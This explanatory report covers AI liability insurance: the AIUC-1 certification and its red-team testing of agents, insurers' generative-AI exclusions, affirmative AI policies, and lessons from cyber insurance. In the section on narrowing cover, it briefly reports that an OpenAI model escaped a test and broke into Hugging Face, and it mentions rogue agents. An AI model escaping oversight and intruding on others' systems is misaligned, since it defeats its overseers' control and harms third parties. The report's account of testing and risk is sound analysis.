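Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls, which are specific measures that a company should or may take. A company whose agent makes payments should restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log its actions. Having staff approve sensitive actions is optional. A developer could therefore earn the certificate without staff approval, the safeguard that cut the bank agent's premium by a quarter, and an underwriter who wants that safeguard still has to ask for it.

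*What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, explains that an internal agent with little access to data has to meet fewer requirements than one that talks to customers and can see sensitive records.

AIUC updates the standard every quarter. In early 2026 it merged two requirements into others, and by July it had added two that matter mainly for agents that write software. Under the first, a company should detect passwords and access keys that users paste into their prompts, keep them out of the code the agent writes, and securely store any the agent needs. Under the second, the agent should use standard defences against common attacks on websites, rely on established login software instead of writing its own, and avoid risky software packages. One suggested control is to check that a package exists before including it, because AI models sometimes make up package names. An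 attacker who registers a made-up name can get malicious code into any program that uses it.

AIUC-1 requires little on catastrophes, where Trout expects insurers to do the most good. Its society domain has two requirements, one on cyberattacks and one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both rely mainly on the foundation model developer's own test results. Monitoring the agent for such misuse is optional. These light requirements may be reasonable for a company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model. But AIUC-1 has no controls for the model's developer, so it puts little direct pressure on the companies that could cause the $5 billion accident.

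### From an audit to an insurance policy

The audit typically takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide by Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited. AIUC compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps it fill the gaps. Then AIUC attacks the agent in simulated scenarios to see whether it invents answers, leaks data or misuses its tools. Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. If it does, AIUC issues a certificate, which lasts twelve months if the company repeats the tests at least every three months.

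Schellman stresses that it assesses companies but does not advise them. AIUC, by contrast, writes the standard, helps companies prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took fees from the companies they rated and inflated some of the ratings.

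Zeltser also raises smaller concerns. A company seeking certification picks its own auditor, and auditors want repeat business. AIUC accredits those auditors itself, and no outside body vouches for its accreditation. AIUC-1 also does not define "AI agent", so a company can choose which product to submit and how much of it to include. The certificate may therefore cover a different set of tools from the one a customer uses.

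AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on claims if they certified an unsafe agent. How far this is true depends on who provides the capital. If AIUC acts as a managing general agent, the insurer pays the claims and AIUC loses commission and perhaps the insurer's business, which gives it a weaker reason to be careful. The $15 million AIUC had raised at its launch would not cover many large claims. An insurer that provides the capital therefore has good reason to read the test results and not just the certificate.

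On 11 February 2026, the AI voice company ElevenLabs (2026) announced the first insurance policy for AI voice agents backed by an AIUC-1 certificate. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios modelled on real AI failures, and that such testing gives insurers the risk profiles they need. It did not name the insurers or give the policy limit.

Even if the agents passed all 5,835 tests, an underwriter could be 95% confident only that they would fail fewer than about one in 1,900 similar tests. If AIUC divided the tests evenly, each category had about 417, enough to rule out only failure rates above roughly one in 140. ElevenLabs did not say how many tests its agents failed during testing. An insurer also cannot convert the results directly into an expected number of claims, because the tests are deliberate attacks, which should cause more failures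 than ordinary calls do. It can more safely use the results to compare agents that faced the same tests.

ElevenLabs is the developer, and the businesses that build agents on its platform are deployers that need their own certificates. ElevenLabs tells them that their agents start up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer, whose agent answers questions about property, finished in four weeks. The remaining work matters because, as AIUC points out in its response to the Financial Stability Board, a supplier's certificate does not show that a particular customer has set up its agent safely. The customer decides which data the agent can see, which tools it can use and how much money it can move.

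### When customers demand the certificate

For most developers, losing a large customer is a more immediate threat than losing a lawsuit. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that vendors need insurance to win contracts with large companies, and must adopt insurers' safeguards to get it. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Trout was a consultant to it at the time. Their evidence comes from copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers from copyright claims over its Copilot tools, and within months companies from OpenAI to Adobe were making similar promises. Smaller vendors bought insurance so that customers would believe their promises.

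It is less clear how often customers insist on safety certificates for agents. Schellman reports that large buyers increasingly ask vendors about AI governance, though it earns money from the audits that follow. Zeltser writes more cautiously that the clearest reason to get an AIUC-1 certificate "would be buyers asking for it", and tells vendors they may benefit even if buyers don't ask. The certificate is at least becoming easier for buyers to find. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes AIUC-1 certification in Intercom's entry in its public registry, where customers can look up suppliers' security controls.

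If the certificate becomes a normal condition of contracts, a start-up will have to pay for an audit before it can sell to large companies, whether or not the audit makes its product safer. Even if the standard spreads good practice, it could increase insurers' accumulation risk, because a gap in AIUC's tests would leave the same weakness in every agent that passed them. AIUC warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

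### Four standards and an invented refund policy

Insurers could build their requirements on other documents. One is ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, which is unrelated to the Insurance Services Office, also known as ISO. Another is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. A third is the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which the alliance uses in its STAR for AI certification scheme. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) explains how companies that build AI applications can apply the matrix's 18 domains.

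Trout and colleagues compare all four on one hazard, hallucination, in which an AI model states something false as fact. Air Canada's chatbot did this when it misstated the airline's refund policy.

| Standard | What it requires on invented answers | Pass mark | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | The company must define and document how it checks its AI systems. The standard does not mention invented answers | None | Probably every five years |
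| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing, because it is voluntary. Its profile for generative AI names the risk and recommends ways to measure and reduce it | None | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | The company must check outputs in general, with references to further guidance | None | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | The company needs safeguards against invented answers, outside tests every quarter and a plan for cases that cost customers a lot of money | Yes, according to Trout and colleagues, but the July 2026 text gives no figure | Every quarter |

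This is the main published comparison, and people with a stake in the result wrote part of it. According to the disclaimer, AIUC employs three of the authors, including the lead author, but the author list shows four. These authors tried to be fair by judging all the standards on the same features, using only the published texts and listing AIUC-1's drawbacks. Other co-authors reviewed the section without taking a view on AIUC-1's merits. The choice of features still favours AIUC-1, because it includes frequent revision and performance tests but omits independent accreditation of auditors, where ISO 42001 does better.

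The differences would have mattered at Air Canada. Under ISO 42001, the airline could have written a procedure for checking its chatbot, followed it and passed an audit without ever testing a question about refunds. Under AIUC-1, which is more specific, a company should check facts or flag uncertain answers, and it should validate its sources, for example by requiring citations. A citation alone would not have helped Moffatt, because the chatbot's reply linked to the page that contradicted it.

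A groundedness check might have caught the mistake. This software compares each reply with the company's own documents before it goes out and can block replies that the documents do not support. Prediction Guard, which sells such checks, quotes AIUC-1 as calling for "code or configuration showing groundedness validation" as evidence. An auditor who sees the code knows that the check exists but not how many wrong answers get past it.

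A pass mark would fill that gap. Trout and colleagues compare requiring one to asking for a car's braking distance instead of whether it has brakes. They describe AIUC-1 as the only one of the four that requires companies to reach set scores for certification. But the hallucination controls in the July 2026 text contain no score, only instructions to appoint qualified outside assessors, test at least every quarter, and record the results and the fixes. A bank would need to see the test report to learn whether a certified agent invents one answer in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

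### A precise standard goes out of date sooner

Trout and colleagues write that the length of task an AI agent can finish without help doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double twelve times in the four years the arc-fault interrupter took to get from UL's first investigation to the electrical code. A detailed list of safeguards for today's agents could be useless well before four years had passed.

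ISO 42001 stays current because its requirements are general. A duty to verify AI systems will make as much sense in 2030 as it did in 2023, but an auditor can do little more than confirm that the company has a procedure and follows it. NIST's framework offers more technical suggestions, but none are compulsory. AIUC instead wrote detailed controls and revises them quarterly, which Trout and colleagues admit makes its standard more rigid, more burdensome and "something of a moving target".

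A certificate can also fall behind the standard. A company that passed its yearly audit in June 2026 might hold a valid certificate until June 2027, even though no auditor had checked it against the July rules on generated code. AIUC's quarterly tests would catch only some of the resulting problems. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results for a similar reason.

Another way to keep a precise standard current is to keep the required score the same and update only the tests. For example, a rule could require an agent to resist 99% of known attacks, and testers could add new attacks every quarter, which would change what the rule requires without changing its wording. If the new attacks were harder, an agent that scored 99% in March might score 90% in June without becoming less safe. Someone would have to decide whether that agent had failed, and the company that owns the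 test would have customers on both sides of the decision.

### What a certificate is worth in court

American courts almost never treat certification as decisive in a negligence case, because reasonable care depends on the facts. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for reasonable care as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

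By this test, the developer with the $5 billion risk would be negligent if it skipped the precaution, which costs $1 million a year and prevents an average of $2.5 million in harm. If AIUC-1 does not require the precaution, the developer could have a valid certificate and still lose the case.

A company can follow industry practice and still be liable for negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if the tugs had carried working radios. Few tugs carried them at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

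Standards still affect what judges and juries regard as reasonable. A claimant can point to a common safeguard that the company left out, and the company can show that it did what experts recommend. Trout and colleagues expect NIST's AI framework to carry the most weight. In cybersecurity cases, American courts turn to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and rarely refer to ISO 27001, the international standard for information security. The reason seems to be that NIST's document is free and public and comes from a US government body. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to choose a standard that fits NIST's AI framework, and AIUC says its own standard does.

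Insurers have a particular interest in predictable court rulings, because one unexpected ruling can raise the standard of care for every policyholder at once. A widely accepted industry standard makes such rulings less likely. An audit also produces records that an insurer's lawyers can use to defend the company, though the claimant can use them too. If a March test report lists a flaw and the company has not fixed it by September, the report is strong evidence of carelessness. A company that worries about this may prefer tests that find fewer flaws.

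A standard has more legal force once a legislature adopts it. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself, so a builder who leaves out an arc-fault interrupter that the local code requires cannot easily argue that this was reasonable. A legislature can also reward companies that follow a standard. In 2018, Ohio gave companies a defence against some data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO 27001. Under some proposals for AI, governments would license independent verification organisations, whose certificates would create a presumption that a company had taken reasonable care.

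Trout and colleagues warn that a legislature could lock in a standard that is premature, slow to change or easy to game. The protection would also make a weak standard harder to detect, because victims who might have exposed it in court would lose or never sue. A law that names one edition of a standard goes out of date, but if it always refers to the latest edition, a private body can change legal duties without a vote. Ohio's compromise gives companies a year to adapt when a framework changes, but AIUC-1 is revised quarterly and would change four times in that period.

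## When insurers exclude AI and when they sell cover for it

A standard such as AIUC-1 is useful to an underwriter only if the insurer is willing to cover AI. Most policies do not mention AI, and since January 2026 American insurers have had ready-made wording for excluding it. A smaller group of insurers sells policies that explicitly cover AI.

### Silent AI and silent cyber

Under silent cover, an insurer may have to pay for AI losses because its policy does not exclude them. In an example from the law firm Jones Day (2026), an AI logistics platform fails and delays deliveries, and a cyber or property insurer may have to cover the loss.

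With silent cover, insurers collect no premium for the AI risk. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Policyholders learn what they have bought only when they make a claim. Also in February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Those claims concerned product design, as do several of the suits against chatbot developers.

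Insurers faced the same problem with hacking. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI*, recalls that about twenty years ago they realised that ordinary property and liability policies covered data breaches nobody had priced, a problem they called "silent cyber". After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, but they lost on appeal in 2023 and settled in January 2024.

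In July 2019 Lloyd's ordered its insurers to state in each policy whether they covered cyber losses, and phased the rule in from January 2020. Some insurers responded with new exclusions, but companies could see the gaps and buy separate cyber policies to fill them. CSIS, which wants American regulators to set a similar deadline for AI, estimates that the cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature after the first policies were sold.

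Separate cyber insurance was already on sale when the Insurance Services Office dealt with cyber risk in its standard liability policy. With generative AI, the order has so far been different. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that "admitted" insurers, which sell under a state licence and file their wording with the state, offered no replacement cover. Specialist insurers outside that system do sell AI policies, but a small builder is unlikely to have heard of them.

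Insurers have some reason to be reluctant. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the industry's think tank, applied a standard nine-part test of insurability to generative AI. The technology failed three parts, including the size of the worst possible loss and the insurer's ability to see what the policyholder is doing. Lyons illustrates the first problem with a badly calibrated AI inspection system on a production line, which can pass thousands of faulty items before anyone notices, while a tired human inspector might miss one.

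### The standard exclusions and a broader one

The Insurance Services Office belongs to the data company Verisk. It published its generative-AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026, after insurers asked for them, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' association Big “I”. Each exclusion is an optional endorsement, a page that an insurer attaches to a policy to change its terms. The table compares these exclusions with a much broader one from the insurer W. R. Berkley, based on descriptions in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

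| Exclusion | Policy it changes | AI it applies to | What the insurer stops covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Generative | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Generative | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for harm from products sold or work completed | Generative | Bodily injury and property damage |
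| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional, and fiduciary liability (claims over running staff benefit plans) | Any | Any claim arising from AI |

"Personal and advertising injury" is a fixed list of wrongs, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. An insurer worried mainly about deepfakes could attach CG 40 48 and still cover physical injuries.

The forms define generative AI broadly, as any machine-based system that has learned from data and can "create content or responses". Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a law firm's guide for builders, quotes the full definition, which gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples. A chatbot plainly fits this definition. A model that only scores loan applications creates no text or pictures, but a lawyer could argue that a score is a "response". The definition also doesn't distinguish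 between a company's own model and one inside software it bought.

The exclusions apply to injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, and insurers may read that phrase very broadly. Rosanes describes a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job and loses cover for a later claim that the estimate contributed to. In *What construction companies should know*, the broker Gallagher gives the example of a mistake in an AI-assisted drawing that leads to a structural failure. The insurer could argue that the exclusion applied even if staff had reviewed and approved the drawing.

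Berkley's form goes further and, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". If a client sues an accountant over careless advice and adds that the firm probably used a chatbot, that allegation alone could give the insurer grounds to refuse the claim, even if the firm did not use one. The form also excludes claims over a company's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI, and over its own AI policies and procedures. It is uncertain whether judges will enforce all this, since American courts generally read unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour and no leading case has yet tested an AI exclusion.

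An insurer can also reduce cover without an exclusion. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’*, another law firm's guide, warns policyholders about revised definitions and application questions that narrow a policy that still appears neutral on AI. The definition of "user" is one example. CSIS reports that security officers were told to check it in their cyber policies after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. If "user" means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. Eleven days before the disclosure, Verisk had confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

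### Filing an exclusion and using it

An admitted insurer normally files a new exclusion in each state where it plans to use the wording. Some states have to approve the wording before the insurer can use it, while others let the insurer go ahead unless the regulator objects in time. An underwriter then decides, usually at renewal, whether to attach the exclusion to a particular policy, so an insurer can have approval in 49 states and never use the exclusion.

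CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions, including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 state filing records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there had been none. One group can produce dozens of records by filing the same form in many states and for several kinds of policy, so these figures are a poor measure of how many businesses have lost cover. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, presents the 2,369 records as general liability policies, though the article calls them records.

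Regulators have rarely refused insurers' requests to exclude AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an April 2026 report by the technology news site The Information that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* summarises data from Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, which show just over 41% approved and under 1% refused in roughly the first four months of the year. The two counts cover different filings, and most of the remaining filings in Insuraviews' count were probably still pending. When regulators did refuse, their reasons included overly broad wording, poor definitions of generative AI and conflicts with new state AI laws.

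Some insurers may have filed AI exclusions without any particular plan for AI. The Insurance Services Office put its AI forms in the same multistate filing as exclusions for assault and human trafficking (PropertyCasualty360, 2025), so an insurer that adopted the whole package adopted the AI exclusions too. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed.

There is little evidence of how widely insurers use the exclusions. In April a Gallagher broker told Business Insurance, in *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt the standard exclusions. In July Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. By September most insurers were still silent on AI, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. In October John Doyle, chief executive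 of the broker Marsh, was still arguing against broad exclusions, which he said could create "real confusion and uncertainty". He described AI claims so far as very limited, Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Brokers like Marsh earn money by placing cover, so they have reason to oppose exclusions, but they also see many policies. The January 2027 renewals should give a better idea of how many insurers are using the exclusions.

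Insurers may stop covering large AI losses first. About 40% of the generative-AI exclusions that Insuraviews counted were for umbrella and excess policies, under which an insurer pays only after a lower policy has run out. A company could keep silent cover for its first few million dollars of AI losses and have none above that.

### Policies that name AI

Munich Re has sold aiSure, the oldest of the main products, since 2018. The buyer and the insurer agree on a target, such as an accuracy rate, for a particular AI system, and Munich Re pays if performance falls below it. For one mortgage-screening tool, Munich Re evaluated the system before insuring it. The buyer therefore has to define good performance and show that the system achieves it, which an ordinary liability insurer would not require.

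Armilla, a managing general agent that uses capital from the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Axis, covers underperformance, invented answers and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per policyholder. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover to companies that hold its certificate and keep passing its quarterly tests. Testudo, which entered the market in January 2026, insures medium-sized and large deployers of generative AI against lawsuits brought against them during the policy period.

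Other insurers add AI cover to policies companies already buy. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Beazley's underwriters ask standard questions about how an applicant governs its AI and make cover depend on the answers. AXA XL's cyber endorsement, from October 2024, covers corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act. It applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a law firm whose staff use ChatGPT would not qualify.

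An endorsement that mentions AI can also reduce cover. QBE's endorsement covers some fines under the AI Act, but a broker told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it caps payment for them at 2.5% of the policy limit. On a €10 million policy that is €250,000, while the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fenwick warns of a similar risk with endorsements that list the AI losses they cover, because an insurer may treat any loss not listed as uninsured.

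PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million on separate AI policies, and premiums from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand. The cheapest policies cannot involve much inspection. If an insurer keeps 40% of a $500 premium for costs and profit, it has $200 to cover both, including any inspection, and that would not buy an hour of a good red-teamer's time. Even the $50 million limit is small for a leading developer. OpenAI had reportedly arranged cover of up to $300 million by October 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

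### One chatbot error under different policies

Suppose again that an airline's chatbot misstates the refund rules to 10,000 passengers, and the airline owes them about $6.5 million. Its professional liability policy has a $500,000 deductible, and the insurer pays up to $5 million above that.

If the policy doesn't mention AI, the airline has a fair chance of collecting the $5 million, unless the insurer successfully argues that the payments are refunds, which the policy excludes.

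Attaching CG 40 47 to the airline's general liability policy would not affect cover for the refunds, because that policy would not have paid for them anyway. The exclusion would matter if the chatbot had told a passenger with a blood clot that it was safe to fly and she had died, because her family's claim would be for bodily injury. A Berkley-style exclusion on the professional liability policy would remove all cover for the refund claim.

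Under an affirmative policy that covers false answers up to $25 million, with the same deductible, the insurer would pay $6 million. Under a policy based on performance, the insurer could owe nothing. If the chatbot had two million conversations that year and got only these 10,000 wrong, it was accurate 99.5% of the time, which is above an agreed target of 99%.

| Airline's policy | Insurer pays | Airline pays | What the insurer probably asked for beforehand |
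|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Up to $5 million | At least $1.5 million | Nothing about the chatbot |
| Berkley-style exclusion | Nothing | $6.5 million | Nothing about the chatbot |
| Affirmative, covers false answers | $6 million | $500,000 | Test results and details of safeguards |
| Affirmative, 99% accuracy target | Nothing | $6.5 million | Proof that the chatbot could meet the target |

### Are insurers regulating by withdrawal?

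CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States and is "regulating by withdrawal". It draws a comparison with 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude. Almost all major oil ports require that insurance, so the ships had nowhere to unload and Iran's exports fell sharply. CSIS writes that, for most American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is likewise "effectively prohibited". The paper recommends that governments license independent verification organisations, an idea developed by the nonprofit Fathom, which paid for the research.

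An important weakness in the comparison with tankers is that ports turn away ships without the right insurance, but few customers check whether a supplier's policy has an AI exclusion. Customers ask for general liability insurance, which a company with the exclusion still has. Gallagher warns that builders can appear to meet a contract's insurance terms while having no cover for AI errors. Such a builder will probably keep using AI, perhaps without knowing that it lacks this cover.

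AI use has not stopped. In a survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders that Rosanes cites, 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. Almost all the exclusion filings that Trades Coverage found were for types of policy contractors commonly hold. Perhaps few of these exclusions have reached actual policies yet, so the survey cannot show how contractors will respond to them.

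CSIS also relies on a chart from the Geneva Association that sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are marked "excluded". Whatever the technology, most combinations in such a chart would show no cover, because each kind of policy covers only certain losses. Cyber insurance, for example, isn't expected to pay for physical injuries. A company needs only one policy to cover a given risk, but CSIS notes that the chart shows none for some AI risks.

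Exclusions will deter some companies, but probably not the ones that most need deterring. A firm with $6 billion in assets has a lot to lose from an uninsured accident, so it may drop a risky product or take more care. An exclusion also removes moral hazard for such a firm. But a judgment-proof developer, one with too few assets to pay damages, already has little reason to pay for precautions, and an exclusion gives it no further reason.

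An exclusion also gives a company no guidance on how to be safer, whereas regulation normally gives people something they can do to comply. A builder whose staff checked an AI-assisted drawing loses cover just as surely as one whose staff never looked at it. Under Berkley's wording, even a company that gives up AI could lose cover because a supplier used it.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies and a separate market for AI cover would grow, as one had for cyber. CSIS accepts that recent products give this view some support, and that most current policies are generally understood to cover AI. Its case for worrying about a withdrawal therefore depends mainly on what insurers will do at coming renewals.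 Competition may discourage them from excluding AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make a policy harder to sell, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI.

Insuraviews expects some exclusions to remove all cover for AI and others to restore it for AI use that a company discloses and an auditor can check. Under the second type, the builder could keep its cover by logging its AI use and having an engineer sign off each drawing. The insurer would then be setting a safety requirement that the builder has a reason to meet.

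## Whether insurers' requirements reduce harm

Requiring an engineer to sign off on each AI-assisted drawing reduces harm only if the engineer catches mistakes that the builder would otherwise have missed. The best test would compare similar builders with and without the requirement. Such comparisons are rare because insurers and customers choose each other, so builders with the requirement usually differ from those without it in other ways too. Trout found few studies strong enough to show whether buying insurance by itself reduces losses. Policies that name AI are too new to have a useful claims record, so the evidence has to come from insurance for other risks.

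### Cyber insurance since 2002

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because it also covers a fast-changing technology and its insurers began with few claims to learn from. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives a sceptical account of its record, starting in 2002, when California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data. Victims began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the cost. In a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people.

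In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The government hoped that cyber insurers would spread good security as fire insurers had spread sprinklers. It hoped they would learn from claims which safeguards worked, offer discounts for using them and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. The market did grow, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to make policyholders more secure.

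Part of the problem was missing data. Companies mostly had no legal duty to report attacks unless personal data was breached, and they kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods as defences improved, so insurers could not reliably predict future claims from past ones.

Insurers learned about applicants mainly from long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A technical inspection would have caught this, but it would have cost money and annoyed customers, who could go to an insurer that asked less. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saw little or no change in its premium.

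Insurers were also unsure which safeguards to reward. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers' lawyers kept investigators' findings off the record, which also damaged the insurers' own claims files. Those files do not always show whether the hacked company had a given safeguard, so an insurer could pay thousands of claims and still not know whether multi-factor authentication had made any difference.

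Ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, then caused a surge in claims in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not expected this, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. The American cyber insurance market grew by 61% in 2021, to about $6.5 billion, according to NAIC, the association of state insurance commissioners. Higher prices probably account for much of that growth.

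Trout and colleagues agree that cyber insurers did badly, but they blame competition. While insurers were cutting prices to win customers, no underwriter could insist on multi-factor authentication without losing business. They argue that the ransomware surge might have been smaller if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed every insurer to require it. Nobody can test that claim now, but insurers do now require multi-factor authentication. In reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout notes that insurers also scan policyholders' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form. In 2021, large insurers set up a company, CyberAcuView, to pool their data.

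Geneva Association (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 76% of companies said they had increased their security spending in order to apply for cyber insurance. This is some direct evidence that insurers' requirements change behaviour, but it relies on companies' own reports of what they spent and why, and the survey did not measure whether they suffered fewer attacks. The association also lists insurers' limited ability to tell good risks from bad among the obstacles to better security.

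### What loss ratios can show

An insurer's loss ratio is the share of premiums it pays out in claims. American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% in 2017, according to Trout, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that the ratio reached 53% in 2025, the first time it had passed 50% since the ransomware surge. Trout takes the generally stable ratios as evidence that insurers price cyber risk fairly well.

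An insurer's loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims, can stay the same while harm increases, so loss ratios are not evidence that insurers reduce harm. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $50 million in claims. If claims double and the insurer doubles its premiums, its loss ratio stays at 50% even though the damage has doubled.

Comparing insurers with each other in the same years is more useful, because they all face the same attackers. According to Trout, among the insurers that write the largest and most complex cyber policies, only about the worst 5% had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017, and those ratios rarely went much beyond 130%. An insurer with a low ratio may have made its policyholders safer, but it may also have charged more than its competitors or picked safer customers.

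Insurers can reduce claims by choosing safer customers, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has measured by how much. It compared insurance claims with external scans of companies' computer systems (Carrier Management, 2024). The fifth of companies that looked worst in the scans were 3.17 times as likely to make a claim as the fifth that looked best. When Gallagher Re added facts such as industry and revenue, the worst fifth were 6.93 times as likely. Dropping the worst fifth would have cut the loss ratio by 16.35%, enough to bring a ratio of 60% down to about 50%. An insurer that did this would look much better than its competitors without making any company more secure. The companies it dropped would be as easy to attack as before, and some might have no insurance.

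The same result weakens part of Schwarcz and Wolff's argument. A scan predicts claims without a questionnaire and with little inconvenience to customers, so insurers can charge those with poor security more, at least when the weaknesses are visible from outside.

### The German figures

Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that, over four years, the losses of German companies with cyber insurance rose by about 70%, while the economic impact of cybercrime in Germany rose by 250%. Allianz, which sells cyber insurance, attributes the gap to policyholders' greater awareness of risk, the precautions that insurers require, and insurers' help before and after attacks.

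The 250% figure is hard to reproduce. Allianz's footnote leads to a survey of 1,003 companies by Bitkom (2024), the German digital industry's association. The survey puts total losses for 2024 at €266.6 billion, but this covers all theft, industrial espionage and sabotage, including the kinds that involve no computers. Bitkom attributes 67% of the total, or €178.6 billion, to cyberattacks. For 2021 it reported a cyber share of 59% of €223.5 billion, or about €132 billion. On these figures, losses from cyberattacks rose by about 35% between 2021 and 2024, half the rise that Allianz reports for insured companies.

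Allianz does not say which four years it used. An earlier starting point might give a larger increase, but Bitkom's 2017 and 2019 surveys covered attacks over the previous two years, while the later ones covered a single year. The totals are also rough. Bitkom (2026) gives a range of €211 billion to €270.8 billion for 2026 because 29% of companies only suspected an attack.

Insured losses are also far smaller than the losses Bitkom estimates. German insurers paid €180 million in cyber claims in 2023, according to *Mehr Cyberschäden durch verschärfte IT-Bedrohungslage* (2024), about 0.1% of the €148.2 billion that Bitkom estimated for cyberattacks that year. Yet almost half of firms had cyber insurance in ZEW's *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks*, a 2025 survey of about 1,200 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Either most of what Bitkom counts is damage that insurers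 do not cover, such as the theft of designs, or its estimates are much too high. In both cases, the growth rate of one is a poor guide to the growth rate of the other.

Even with better figures, insured companies would differ from uninsured ones. Tresa Stephens, who heads Allianz's cyber business in North America, says buyers of cyber insurance "tend to be risk aware" and more willing to invest in security. ZEW found that larger firms were more likely to be insured, and larger firms usually have security staff. The insured group was also growing. Germany had about 243,000 cyber policyholders at the end of 2021, a quarter more than a year earlier, according to *Aktuelle Entwicklungen in der Cyberversicherung* (2024). If the 70% is a rise in total payouts, some of it came from new customers, and payouts per insured company rose by less than 70%. Tighter limits and exclusions would make the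 figure understate the damage, because they reduce payouts without reducing the damage itself.

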